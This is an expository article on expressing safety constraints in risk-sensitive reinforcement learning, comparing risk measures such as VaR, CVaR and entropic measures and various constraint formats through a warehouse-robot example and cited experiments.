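# Expressing multiple safety constraints in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

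## Background: costs, policies and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The usual aim is to maximize average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also considers how much outcomes vary around that average, especially how bad the worst ones are. Safety research often treats bad outcomes as separate constraints, so the agent maximizes reward while keeping collisions, spills or overdoses within a limit.

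Consider a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse. Its operator wants as many deliveries as possible but worries that the robot may collide with a shelf or a person, use too much of its battery, or drive into an aisle reserved for staff.

### States, policies and costs

The standard model of such a task is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state $s$, which for the robot includes its position, load and remaining charge, and the positions of people nearby. The agent takes an action $a$, such as driving forward or docking. It then receives a reward $r(s,a)$, such as 1 for each parcel it delivers, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the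 agent takes each action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and randomised otherwise. An episode is one run of the task, from the first state to the last.

Each concern has its own *cost* signal, a non-negative number that the agent receives at a step when something undesirable happens. For the robot, $c_1$ might be 1 at a step with a collision and 0 otherwise, $c_2$ the charge that the step uses up, and $c_3$ 1 at every step inside the restricted aisle. (Requirements about the order of events, such as returning to the dock again and again, fit this scheme less easily, and researchers often write them in temporal logic instead.) The *total cost* for concern $k$ adds up the signal over the episode:

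$$C_k = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, c_k(s_t, a_t).$$

The total is a random quantity, because the environment and perhaps the policy involve chance.

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 100 counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start. Discounting makes sense for money but less so for injuries. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ for the problem of limiting the probability of a high total cost, reasoning that in many engineering applications a future threat matters as much as a present one. They also assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, which keeps the undiscounted sum finite.

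A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) puts the pieces together. With $K$ cost signals and $K$ limits $d_1, \dots, d_K$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le d_k, \quad k = 1,\dots,K.$$

For the robot, $K = 3$. The operator might allow an average of 0.01 collisions, 80 units of charge and half a step in the restricted aisle per episode. A policy is feasible if it meets all three limits, and using less charge than allowed does not raise the limit on collisions.

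An ordinary MDP usually has an optimal policy that is deterministic. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that with constraints, the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose a fast route earns 10 with an expected cost of 4, a slow route earns 6 with no cost, and the limit is 1. A deterministic robot has to take the slow route and earns 6. A robot that takes the fast route one time in four earns 7 on average, at an expected cost of exactly 1. Optimal policies need little randomisation. By a theorem in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), $K$ constraints require at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic policy uses, counted over all states.

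CMDPs are also fairly easy to solve when the model is known and small. If $x(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, then the expected total cost is $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c_k(s,a)$. The expected reward has the same form, and the problem becomes a linear program in $x$. This works because expected cost depends only on average visit counts, which also means that it is the same whether the costly visits are spread evenly over all episodes or concentrated in a few.

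### Two policies with the same average

Suppose the collision cost measures damage rather than the number of contacts. Under Policy A, the robot scrapes along a shelf on every run, and its total cost is always 10. Under Policy B, it touches nothing in 95% of runs, but in the other 5% it knocks over a rack at a cost of 200. B's average cost per run is therefore 0.05 × 200 = 10, the same as A's.

Policies A and B both have an expected cost of 10, so any limit on expected cost either admits both or rejects both. Yet the worst tenth of outcomes averages 10 under A and 100 under B, where half of those runs cost 200 and the other half cost nothing. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, arguing that constraints on expected values neglect possibly catastrophic events in the tail of the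 distribution.

People do not treat such pairs as equal either. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives the corresponding example with gains, a choice between a lottery that pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and a sure 50. Both have the same expected value, but most people take the sure amount.

### Measures of risk

A *risk measure* turns the distribution of a total cost $C$ into one number, usually in a way that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The oldest candidate is the variance,

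$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[(C - \mathbb{E}[C])^2\big],$$

which is 0 for A and $0.95 \cdot 10^2 + 0.05 \cdot 190^2 = 1900$ for B. It does tell the two policies apart. The trouble is that pleasant surprises raise it as well. A policy that costs 10 in 95% of runs and nothing in the rest never does worse than A, but its variance is 4.75, so a tight enough limit on variance would reject the better policy. Variance is awkward to compute with, too. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that finding the best trade-off between mean and variance in a discounted MDP is NP-hard even when the model is known, which means that nobody has an efficient general method for it.

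The remaining measures look at the upper end of the cost distribution. Two of them need a *tail fraction* $\delta$, the share of worst outcomes that matters. *Value-at-risk* (VaR) is the total cost that the agent exceeds with probability at most $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(C) = \min\{z : P(C > z) \le \delta\}.$$

The value-at-risk of A is 10 at every $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.1$, the value-at-risk of B is 0, because only 5% of runs cost more than 0. B therefore looks safer than A by this measure, and it would look safer even if the falling rack cost two million instead of 200. At $\delta = 0.04$, the value-at-risk of B is 200.

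Another defect of VaR is that the VaR of a combined cost can exceed the sum of the VaRs of the individual hazards. If two independent hazards each have the distribution of B and $\delta = 0.05$, each has a VaR of 0. But the chance that at least one of them occurs is 0.0975, which exceeds $\delta$, so the VaR of the combined cost is 200.

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average total cost over the worst fraction $\delta$ of outcomes. With $v$ for $\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(C)$, the formula is

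$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C) = \frac{1}{\delta}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[C\,\mathbf{1}_{\{C > v\}}\big] + v\,\big(\delta - P(C > v)\big)\Big).$$

The first term covers the outcomes beyond $v$, and the second fills the rest of the tail with outcomes at $v$ itself. The result for A is 10. The result for B is $(200 \cdot 0.05 + 0 \cdot 0.05)/0.1 = 100$ at $\delta = 0.1$. It is the mean, 10, at $\delta = 1$, and 200 when $\delta$ is 0.05 or below.

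Some definitions omit the second term. Prashanth and Fu write CVaR as the mean of the costs strictly above VaR, which gives 200 for B at $\delta = 0.1$. Averaging the costs at or above VaR instead gives 10, since every run costs at least 0. All these versions agree for continuous distributions, but costs in reinforcement learning are often counts of events, which are discrete. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) distinguished the variants and showed that the version with the second term is *coherent* for every distribution with a finite average loss. Coherence requires four conditions: a cost that is never higher than another must not measure as riskier, scaling a cost scales its risk, adding a fixed amount to a cost adds that amount to its risk, and the risk of a sum is never more than the sum of the risks. VaR breaks only the last condition. CVaR satisfies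 it in the example of the two hazards with $\delta = 0.05$, where each hazard has a CVaR of 200 and their sum has a CVaR of 210.

There is a second way to write CVaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) introduced in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* for financial portfolios and on which much of the later work on learning rests:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \tfrac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\Big\}, \qquad (x)^+ = \max(x,0).$$

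Conditional value-at-risk is also the minimum, over thresholds $\nu$, of $\nu$ plus the average overshoot above $\nu$ divided by $\delta$, where costs below $\nu$ count as zero overshoot. For B at $\delta = 0.1$, a threshold between 0 and 200 gives $100 + 0.5\nu$, which is smallest at $\nu = 0$ and again comes to 100. The minimizing threshold is the value-at-risk. The formula is useful because only an ordinary expectation remains once $\nu$ is fixed.

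CVaR gives every outcome in the tail the same weight and everything outside it none. A *spectral risk measure* allows a gentler profile. If $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile of the total cost, then

$$\rho_\phi(C) = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where the weights $\phi(u)$ are non-negative, do not fall as $u$ rises, and integrate to 1. CVaR is the case in which $\phi$ is $1/\delta$ on the top fraction $\delta$ of quantiles and 0 below. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, use the fact that every spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs with different tail fractions. Half the mean plus half the CVaR at $\delta = 0.1$, for example, gives 10 for A and 55 for B.

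The *entropic* or exponential measure works without a tail fraction:

$$\rho_\eta(C) = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta C}\big], \qquad \eta > 0.$$

The exponential magnifies large costs before the averaging, and the logarithm returns the result to the units of cost. For small $\eta$ the measure is close to $\mathbb{E}[C] + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(C)$. Policy A has the value 10 for every $\eta$. Policy B has a value of about 11.0 at $\eta = 0.001$, 27.7 at $\eta = 0.01$ and 170 at $\eta = 0.1$, approaching the policy's worst-case cost of 200 as $\eta$ grows. For policy B the approximation is good at $\eta = 0.001$ but already poor at $\eta = 0.01$, where it gives 19.5. Chow and colleagues remark that $\eta$ is often hard to choose. As the example shows, it cannot be read directly as a probability, and its effect depends on the units of the cost.

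| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 0 | 1900 |
| VaR, δ = 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| VaR, δ = 0.01 | 10 | 200 |
| CVaR, δ = 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR, δ = 0.01 | 10 | 200 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at δ = 0.1 | 10 | 55 |
| Entropic, η = 0.01 | 10 | 27.7 |

The Greek letters in these formulas have different meanings across the literature. From here on, δ is always the tail fraction, so a small δ is the cautious choice. Many papers use α instead, with two opposite meanings. It is the tail fraction for Acerbi and Tasche, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, and Moghimi and Ku. For Chow and colleagues it is a confidence level, so that δ = 1 − α, although one of their sentences describes CVaR as the average over the worst α-fraction. Rockafellar and Uryasev use β for a confidence level, usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, while Lee and colleagues use it for a tail fraction. Reading a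 confidence level of 0.95 as a tail fraction gives a CVaR of about 10.5 for Policy B instead of the correct 200. Signs also differ, because papers about rewards treat low values as the bad ones. Moghimi and Ku's weights therefore never increase with the quantile, whereas weights for costs never decrease.

### Risk in the objective and risk in a constraint

A risk measure can enter a decision problem in two places. The first is the objective, where it replaces the expectation, so that the agent maximises a risk-adjusted reward and nothing else. This is risk-sensitive control in the narrow sense, and it goes back to Howard and Matheson's 1972 paper *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They maximised the certain equivalent of the reward under an exponential utility. The certain equivalent is the sure amount that the decision maker would accept in exchange for the uncertain reward. Bäuerle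 and Jaśkiewicz note that "risk-sensitive" often still refers only to the entropic measure.

The alternative is to leave expected reward as the objective and put the risk measure into the constraints:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho_k(C_k) \le d_k, \quad k = 1,\dots,K.$$

Each concern can then have its own measure and its own tail fraction. The operator might hold collisions to a CVaR limit at δ = 0.01 and battery use to a plain average. Prashanth and Fu see a practical advantage in constraints, because the people who set a limit usually understand what it means. A traffic engineer can ask for a 99% chance that a delay stays under an hour, but would struggle to express the same requirement as a value of η. The case for constraints is stronger still with several concerns, since using a single risk-adjusted objective means deciding,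 before learning can begin, how bad a broken shelf is relative to a trespass into the staff aisle.

Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs is the standard reference for the constrained half of this formulation, though research on such problems is decades older. Researchers began using risk measures in the constraints of learning problems only in the 2010s. In 2015, Chow and colleagues named only a few predecessors, the earliest from 2013, and their own problem had a single risk constraint. Lee and colleagues now allow a risk measure in the objective and in any number of constraints at once, though they apply it to the reward at each step rather than to the total over an episode.

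## The forms a single safety constraint can take

A limit of the form $\rho(C) \le d$ applies to the total cost of an episode, but operators often have other kinds of requirements. They may want the robot never to exceed a certain speed, or to stay out of the staff aisle in nearly every run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven formats from the literature, all of which keep expected reward as the objective and differ only in the constraint. Below, an episode has steps $t = 0, \dots, T$, $c_t$ means $c(s_t,a_t)$, and $U$ is a set of unsafe states.

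### Limits on averages

The most common form is the CMDP's limit on expected total cost, $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$, such as at most 0.01 collisions per run on average. About half of the algorithms the survey lists use it. Expected cost has the same structure as expected reward, so a programmer can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and train on the difference with ordinary methods.

A close relative limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states:

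$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t \in U)\Big] \le d.$$

The robot may spend an average of at most half a step per run in the staff aisle. To set this limit, the designer only has to mark the aisle on a map and need not decide how bad a visit is.

An expectation can also apply to every step separately:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le d_t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If the cost is 1 for a collision, this might mean that the robot's chance of colliding is at most 0.0001 at each step. The designer chooses the limits $d_t$ in advance. Each average is still taken over all episodes, so ten steps can each meet their limit even if all their collisions happen in the same few episodes.

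### Limits on probabilities

The *joint chance constraint* limits the probability that the agent is ever unsafe during a run:

$$P(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) \le \delta.$$

The robot may enter the staff aisle in at most 2% of runs. "Joint" here means jointly over time, which is different from putting several requirements under one probability.

Under this format, a run with one unsafe step counts the same as a run with a hundred, so the constraint does not discourage further unsafe steps once the robot has entered the aisle. A more surprising problem is that a policy can sometimes save energy by failing on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single decision between an action that uses no energy and always fails, and one that uses 1 unit and succeeds half the time. If the required chance of success is 25%,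 the policy with the lowest average energy use chooses each action half the time, so it deliberately fails in half of its runs. Schmid and colleagues propose counting energy only in runs that stay safe, and under that objective always choosing the second action is also optimal. In their simulation of a delivery robot with a required success rate of 60%, this change lowered the average energy use of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7. The standard policy had been "giving up" on some deliveries and taking a long, safe route on the others. The change makes sense when a failure is final, as when a drone crashes, because the energy used in that run no longer matters. It makes less sense when the failure is an office getting a little too warm, because the energy still has to be paid for.

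The remaining three formats in the survey require safety *almost surely*, that is, with probability 1. Applied to the total cost, this gives

$$P\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d\Big) = 1.$$

The robot never uses more than 100 units of charge in a run. Applied to each step with a fixed limit, it gives

$$P(c_t \le d) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

With speed as the cost, the robot never drives faster than 1 metre per second. The last format lets the limit change over time:

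$$P(c_t \le d_t) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The speed limit might fall to half a metre per second at step 500, when the day shift arrives.

Researchers have used the per-step versions for applications such as planetary exploration and medical treatment, where even the learning phase has to be safe. The survey lists algorithms for the fixed limit, most of which guarantee safety during training, unlike most of the online algorithms for expected total cost. But requiring safety with probability 1 is very strict in a random environment. If a person may step in front of a robot at any moment, perhaps no policy that moves at all can rule out a collision.

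A small allowance for failure makes the almost-sure limit on total cost more practical:

$$P(C \le d) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses this form, with a separate cost, limit and $\delta$ for each constraint. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the almost-sure version. This form differs from the joint chance constraint above because it tolerates some cost in every run. For example, the robot might be allowed up to three minor scrapes per run and have to meet that limit in at least 98% of runs.

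### Limits on the spread and the tail

Wachi and colleagues leave risk measures out of their comparison, apart from a short remark on variance. A variance limit, $\mathrm{Var}(C) \le d$, suits an operator who wants the robot's use of charge to be predictable enough to plan charging slots, say with a standard deviation of at most 5 units. The survey's formula concerns the reward and has a small error. It takes the variance of the value function, which is already an average and has no variance. The intended quantity is the variance of the return, the total reward of a run.

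A quantile limit, $\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(C) \le d$, is equivalent to the chance constraint on total cost, $P(C \le d) \ge 1-\delta$. If the chance constraint holds, then $d$ is one of the values over which the definition of VaR takes the minimum, so VaR is at most $d$. Conversely, if VaR is at most $d$, then $P(C \le d)$ is at least $P(C \le \mathrm{VaR}_\delta(C))$, which is at least $1-\delta$.

*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024) used this equivalence to train agents on three simulated navigation tasks. Each episode had 1000 steps, each step with a collision added 1 to the episode's cost, and the limit was 15. A standard method for expected cost kept the average near 15, as intended, but fewer than 70% of its episodes stayed within the limit. The quantile method stayed within the limit in 89 to 90% of episodes when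 the target was 90%, and in 93 to 95% when the target was 95%, so it fell slightly short in several cases. The stricter target also lowered the return, from 16.1 to 14.2 on the easiest task and from 0.77 to −0.66 on the task with moving obstacles.

Unlike either of these notations, a CVaR limit, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C) \le d$, accounts for how far the cost of a bad run exceeds $d$. With $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, Policy B from the previous section (a cost of 200 in 5% of runs) passes the quantile limit but fails the CVaR limit. CVaR is never below VaR at the same $\delta$, so any policy that passes the CVaR limit also passes the quantile limit and therefore satisfies the chance constraint, usually by a margin.

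Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, allow a different spectral measure in each constraint, $\rho_\phi(C) \le d$. Besides CVaR they use a power-shaped weighting, which in terms of the tail fraction is

$$\phi(u) = \tfrac{1}{\delta}\,u^{(1-\delta)/\delta}.$$

At $\delta = 1$ all quantiles have the same weight. As $\delta$ falls, weight shifts smoothly towards the worst outcomes, without the sharp cutoff of CVaR. For Policy B the measure is $200\,(1 - 0.95^{1/\delta})$, which is about 80 at $\delta = 0.1$, compared with 100 for CVaR. If the robot's damage limit were 90, Policy B would therefore satisfy the constraint under this measure but violate it under CVaR.

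The broadest format applies a function to the total cost before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(C)] \le 0.$$

This is an *expected-utility* limit, and the designer builds the limit into $g$. Several earlier formats are special cases. Setting $g(C) = C - d$ limits the expected total cost, and $g(C) = \mathbf{1}(C > d) - \delta$ gives the chance constraint. With $g(C) = e^{\eta C} - e^{\eta d}$, the limit is equivalent to requiring that the entropic measure be at most $d$. *Fixed-point equations solving Risk-sensitive MDP with constraint* (2022) studies a limit on the average exponential of the cost, where the constraint and the reward may have different discount factors.

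Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, chose the excess over a budget, $g(C) = (C-b)^+$. For the robot, this means that the first $b$ units of charge are free and only the overshoot counts. Taken literally, the constraint $\mathbb{E}[(C-b)^+] \le 0$ is the almost-sure limit again, because a quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore allow a small tolerance. On a driving task with a budget of 25, they compared this limit with a limit on the mean, using otherwise the same agent:

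| Limit on | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% | 46.0 |
| Excess over budget | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31.4 |

The excess limit removed about three quarters of the overruns and lowered the return by about 2%. Since only the function $g$ differs between the two agents, this comparison is better evidence for the effect of the format than a comparison between unrelated algorithms. It does not show that reducing overruns always lowers the return so little. A variant that Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained for this single budget exceeded it in only 0.7% of episodes, but its return was 30.1.

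A limit on CVaR is almost an expected-utility limit too. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula expresses CVaR as an ordinary expectation once the threshold $\nu$ is fixed, so the only complication is that the learner has to find $\nu$ as well as a policy. Replacing $(x)^+/\delta$ in that formula with other functions gives the *optimized certainty equivalents*, a family of measures that Lee and colleagues use. The entropic measure is the member that uses $(e^{\eta x}-1)/\eta$.

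Lee and colleagues apply these measures to the cost of single steps, so their limits do not distinguish between some very different policies. If one robot incurs a cost of 1 at all ten steps of an episode, but only in one run out of ten, and another incurs a cost of 1 at one random step in every run, then 10% of all steps cost 1 for both robots. Without discounting, any risk measure on the pooled steps therefore gives them the same value. However, the total cost per run in the worst tenth of runs is 10 for the first robot and 1 for the second. A per-step measure is right for hazards that consist of a single moment, such as a violent jolt, but it does not show whether costs are concentrated in a few runs.

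Instead of committing to one measure, a designer can choose a reference distribution and require that the policy's cost be no higher than the reference's at any quantile. The policy then does at least as well as the reference under every spectral measure, because each is an average of quantiles with non-negative weights. Such comparisons of whole distributions are known as *stochastic dominance*. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses them in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements.

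The formats differ both in what the designer has to supply and in what they leave out:

| Format | What the designer supplies | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Cost, limit, discount factor | Whether a few runs carry most of the cost |
| Expected unsafe visits | Unsafe states, limit, discount factor | The same, and how bad each visit is |
| Joint chance constraint | Unsafe states, probability | Number and severity of unsafe steps |
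| Expected cost at each step | Cost, one limit per step | Whether bad steps fall in the same run |
| Almost-sure total cost | Cost, limit, discount factor | How rare a violation would be |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | Cost, one limit | Build-up of small costs |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limit | Cost, one limit per step | Build-up of small costs |
| Variance | Cost, limit | The average itself, and whether deviations are good or bad |
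| Quantile, or chance constraint on total cost | Cost, limit, tail fraction | Size of the overshoot |
| CVaR | Cost, limit, tail fraction | Outcomes outside the tail |
| Spectral | Cost, limit, weight for each quantile | Differences that cancel out in the weighted average |
| Expected utility | Cost, function $g$ | Differences to which $g$ gives no weight, such as costs below the budget |

### Rewriting one format as another

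Algorithms exist for some formats and not for others, so it helps to know when one format can replace another. Wachi and colleagues define two relations between formats. One format *can be transformed* into another if, for every constraint in the first, there is a constraint in the second that admits exactly the same policies. The second is a *conservative approximation* of the first if, for every constraint in the first, there is a constraint in the second that admits only policies the original admits, though perhaps not all. This second relation is weak by itself, because a constraint that no policy can meet is a conservative approximation of any constraint. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the definition how much reward the replacement will lose.

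Some transformations are immediate. A limit on unsafe visits is a limit on total cost in which every unsafe state costs 1, and a fixed speed limit is a changing one that happens not to change. The survey also makes a bolder claim, namely that limits on total cost can be transformed into limits on each step. Its argument tracks the budget that remains. Start with $\eta_0 = d$ and update

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

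Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the remaining budget in the units of the next step, where costs count for less. Because costs are never negative, a budget that falls below zero stays there. A run therefore keeps its total cost within $d$ exactly when $c_t \le \eta_t$ at every step. Wachi and colleagues conclude that almost-sure total cost is a special case of the almost-sure format with changing limits, where $d_t = \eta_t$. For expected total cost, they average both sides and set $d_t = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_t]$, the average remaining budget under the policy $\pi$.

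The statement about single runs is correct, but the conclusion does not follow if the limits $d_t$ are fixed numbers, as the survey's definitions require. Suppose an episode has two steps and a budget of 1, and at each step the robot can take a shortcut with cost 1 or a detour with cost 0. A policy that takes the shortcut only at step 0 stays within the budget, as does one that takes it only at step 1. The per-step limits must therefore allow both policies, which requires $d_0 \ge 1$ and $d_1 \ge 1$. But these limits also allow a policy that takes the shortcut twice, which has a total cost of 2. The policies and costs are deterministic, so the example refutes both the expectation and almost-sure versions. It also holds with discounting, because the total cost of two shortcuts is then $1 + \gamma$, which is still more than 1.

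The survey's limits avoid this problem only because they are not fixed. In the almost-sure case, $\eta_1$ is 0 for a robot that took the shortcut at step 0 and $1/\gamma$ for one that did not. This can work if the state includes the agent's remaining budget. In the expected-cost case, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_t]$ depends on the policy being evaluated, so nobody can specify the limits in advance.

Per-step limits that are fixed numbers can only approximate a limit on the total conservatively. The designer can divide the budget $d$ into per-step limits $d_t$ so that $\sum_t \gamma^t d_t \le d$, and any policy that meets all of them then also meets the limit on the total. In the example, a limit of 0.5 at each step excludes the policy that spends 2, but it also excludes both acceptable policies. Wachi and colleagues recommend per-step formats as promising because they are easier to handle than cumulative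 ones, but using them for a requirement on the total means either adding memory or excluding some acceptable policies.

### Replacing a probability by an expected count

Another of the survey's theorems concerns the joint chance constraint, which is hard to handle directly because it depends on the run as a whole. The usual way round this is the *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Applied to the steps of a run, it gives

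$$P(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) \;\le\; \sum_t P(s_t \in U) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbf{1}(s_t \in U)\Big].$$

The last expression is the expected number of unsafe steps. If it is at most $\delta$, so is the probability of ever being unsafe. The theorem states that constraining the expected cost at each step conservatively approximates the joint chance constraint, but its proof shows this for the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Both versions are true, and the stated one follows from bounding the risk at each step, $P(s_t \in U) \le d_t$, with bounds $d_t$ that sum to $\delta$.

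How much the bound gives away depends on how long violations last. If $N$ is the number of unsafe steps in a run, then

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = P(N \ge 1)\cdot \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1],$$

so the expected count exceeds the probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in the runs that have any. Suppose that the robot enters the staff aisle in 2% of runs and needs ten steps to get out again. The probability is 0.02 and the expected count is 0.2. The robot meets a chance limit of 2% exactly, but it fails a limit of 0.02 on the count by a factor of ten, and would have to cut its visits to one run in 500 to pass. Raising the count limit to 0.2 is not a safe repair. It would also admit a robot that enters the aisle for a single step in 20% of runs.

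The inequality also fails with discounting. If the robot enters the aisle in 2% of runs, always for one step at $t = 100$, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ its discounted count is about 0.007. The robot would therefore meet a limit of 0.01 on that count while breaking a chance limit of 1%. The survey avoids this by setting $\gamma = 1$ in the theorem, although its definition of the format requires $\gamma$ below 1.

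In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) describe the union bound as the historical treatment of joint chance constraints. Engineers have made the bound less conservative by repeatedly reallocating the risk among the steps. Cordiano and colleagues avoid the bound by counting only the first violation in each run, so the expected count equals the probability that a run contains a violation.

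Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much reward the replacement can cost. Let $P^\star$ be the best expected reward under the chance constraint, and $\hat P^\star$ the best under the rule that at least a fraction $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ of steps must be safe on average. With $T+1$ steps in a run, that rule is the same as allowing at most $\delta$ unsafe steps per run. Chen and colleagues prove that

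$$\hat P^\star \;\le\; P^\star \;\le\; \hat P^\star + \hat\lambda^\star\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

The left inequality holds because, by the union bound, every policy that satisfies the count rule also satisfies the chance constraint. For the right inequality, consider a policy that stays safe throughout a share $1-\delta$ of its runs. On average, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of its steps is safe, so it satisfies a looser count rule. The slack between the original count rule and the looser one is $\delta T/(T+1)$. The optimal *multiplier*, $\hat\lambda^\star$, bounds the reward gained per unit of slack, so the total gain is at most the product of the two. The argument assumes that the agent can represent every possible policy.

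In a run of 100 steps with $\delta = 0.05$, the strict rule allows 0.05 unsafe steps on average and the loose rule allows 5. Because of this slack, the upper bound can be far from the true value, as it sometimes was in Chen and colleagues' navigation experiments. A smaller $\delta$ reduces the slack but may make each unit of it matter more, so the gap between the bound and the true value may not close quickly. The gap closed as safety rose in a task with a flexible policy class, but not in another task with longer episodes and a cruder policy class.

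Chen and colleagues also compared the two formats in training, using a moon lander task and the navigation benchmarks PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. The moon lander task had a required safety level of 95%, and a run counted as safe if the lander's speed stayed below 0.9 throughout.

| Share of runs that stayed safe | No constraint | Count of safe steps | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
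| PointGoal1 | 80.6% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
| CarGoal1 | 79.9% | 89.4% | 99.1% |

On CarGoal1 the chance constraint also earned almost twice the return of the count constraint, 14.6 against 7.9. On PointGoal1 the returns were 6.8 and 5.6, a small difference given a spread of about 6 for each. The lander result doesn't fit the theory well. A policy that truly met the strict count rule at this level would be safe in at least 95% of runs, so the 89% means that training either failed to meet the rule or used a looser one. The two constrained agents on the benchmarks also used different learning algorithms, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from the format. The navigation experiments, in which Chen and colleagues trained policies in both formats with a range of fixed penalties and tested each over 500 episodes, are more direct evidence. At equal safety, the chance constraint generally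 gave the higher return.

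## What it means to impose several constraints at once

The operator of the warehouse robot worries about collisions, battery charge and the staff aisle all at the same time. There are three ways to turn such a list into constraints. *Separate limits* cap each cost by itself, $\rho_k(C_k) \le d_k$ for every $k$. A *summed limit* caps the total of all costs, $\rho(C_1 + \dots + C_K) \le d$. A *joint limit* caps the probability that anything at all goes wrong:

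$$P(C_k > d_k \text{ for some } k) \le \delta.$$

A limit on the sum of several harms requires a common unit, such as money, and lets the agent trade one harm for another. For example, a robot that never enters the aisle may use up the whole limit through collisions. A joint limit avoids the need for a common unit because it depends only on whether a run breaks any requirement.

Which policy counts as safer can depend on the reading. Suppose that a collision and a battery failure each occur in 5% of runs and each add a cost of 100. The two events might always occur together, occur independently, or never occur in the same run.

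| | Same runs | Independent | Never the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of each cost, δ = 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR of the sum, δ = 0.05 | 200 | 105 | 100 |
| Chance that anything fails | 5% | 9.75% | 10% |

Separate limits cannot distinguish the three cases, since each limit depends only on the distribution of one cost. A joint limit favours failures that coincide, because fewer runs then contain a failure. The expected sum is 10 in all three cases, but a CVaR limit on the sum favours failures on different runs, because a run with both failures has the highest total cost. If any failure closes the warehouse for the day, the joint limit is the better choice for the operator. If there is only one repair crew, a collision and a dead battery on the same run are probably worse than one of each on different days, so a CVaR limit on the sum is more suitable.

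### Splitting one probability among several requirements

If requirement $k$ fails with probability $p_k$, the probability that at least one requirement fails is between the largest $p_k$ and the sum of all the $p_k$. Two separate limits of 5% therefore allow up to a 10% chance that at least one requirement fails.

Joint limits are harder to handle than separate ones, so engineers often split them. The union bound works across requirements just as it does across time steps. If the separate allowances $\delta_k$ add up to at most $\delta$, meeting each of them guarantees the joint limit. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) notes that the allowances are usually equal, because treating them as further unknowns tends to make the problem intractable. With equal allowances, a joint limit of 5% on two requirements becomes 2.5% for each.

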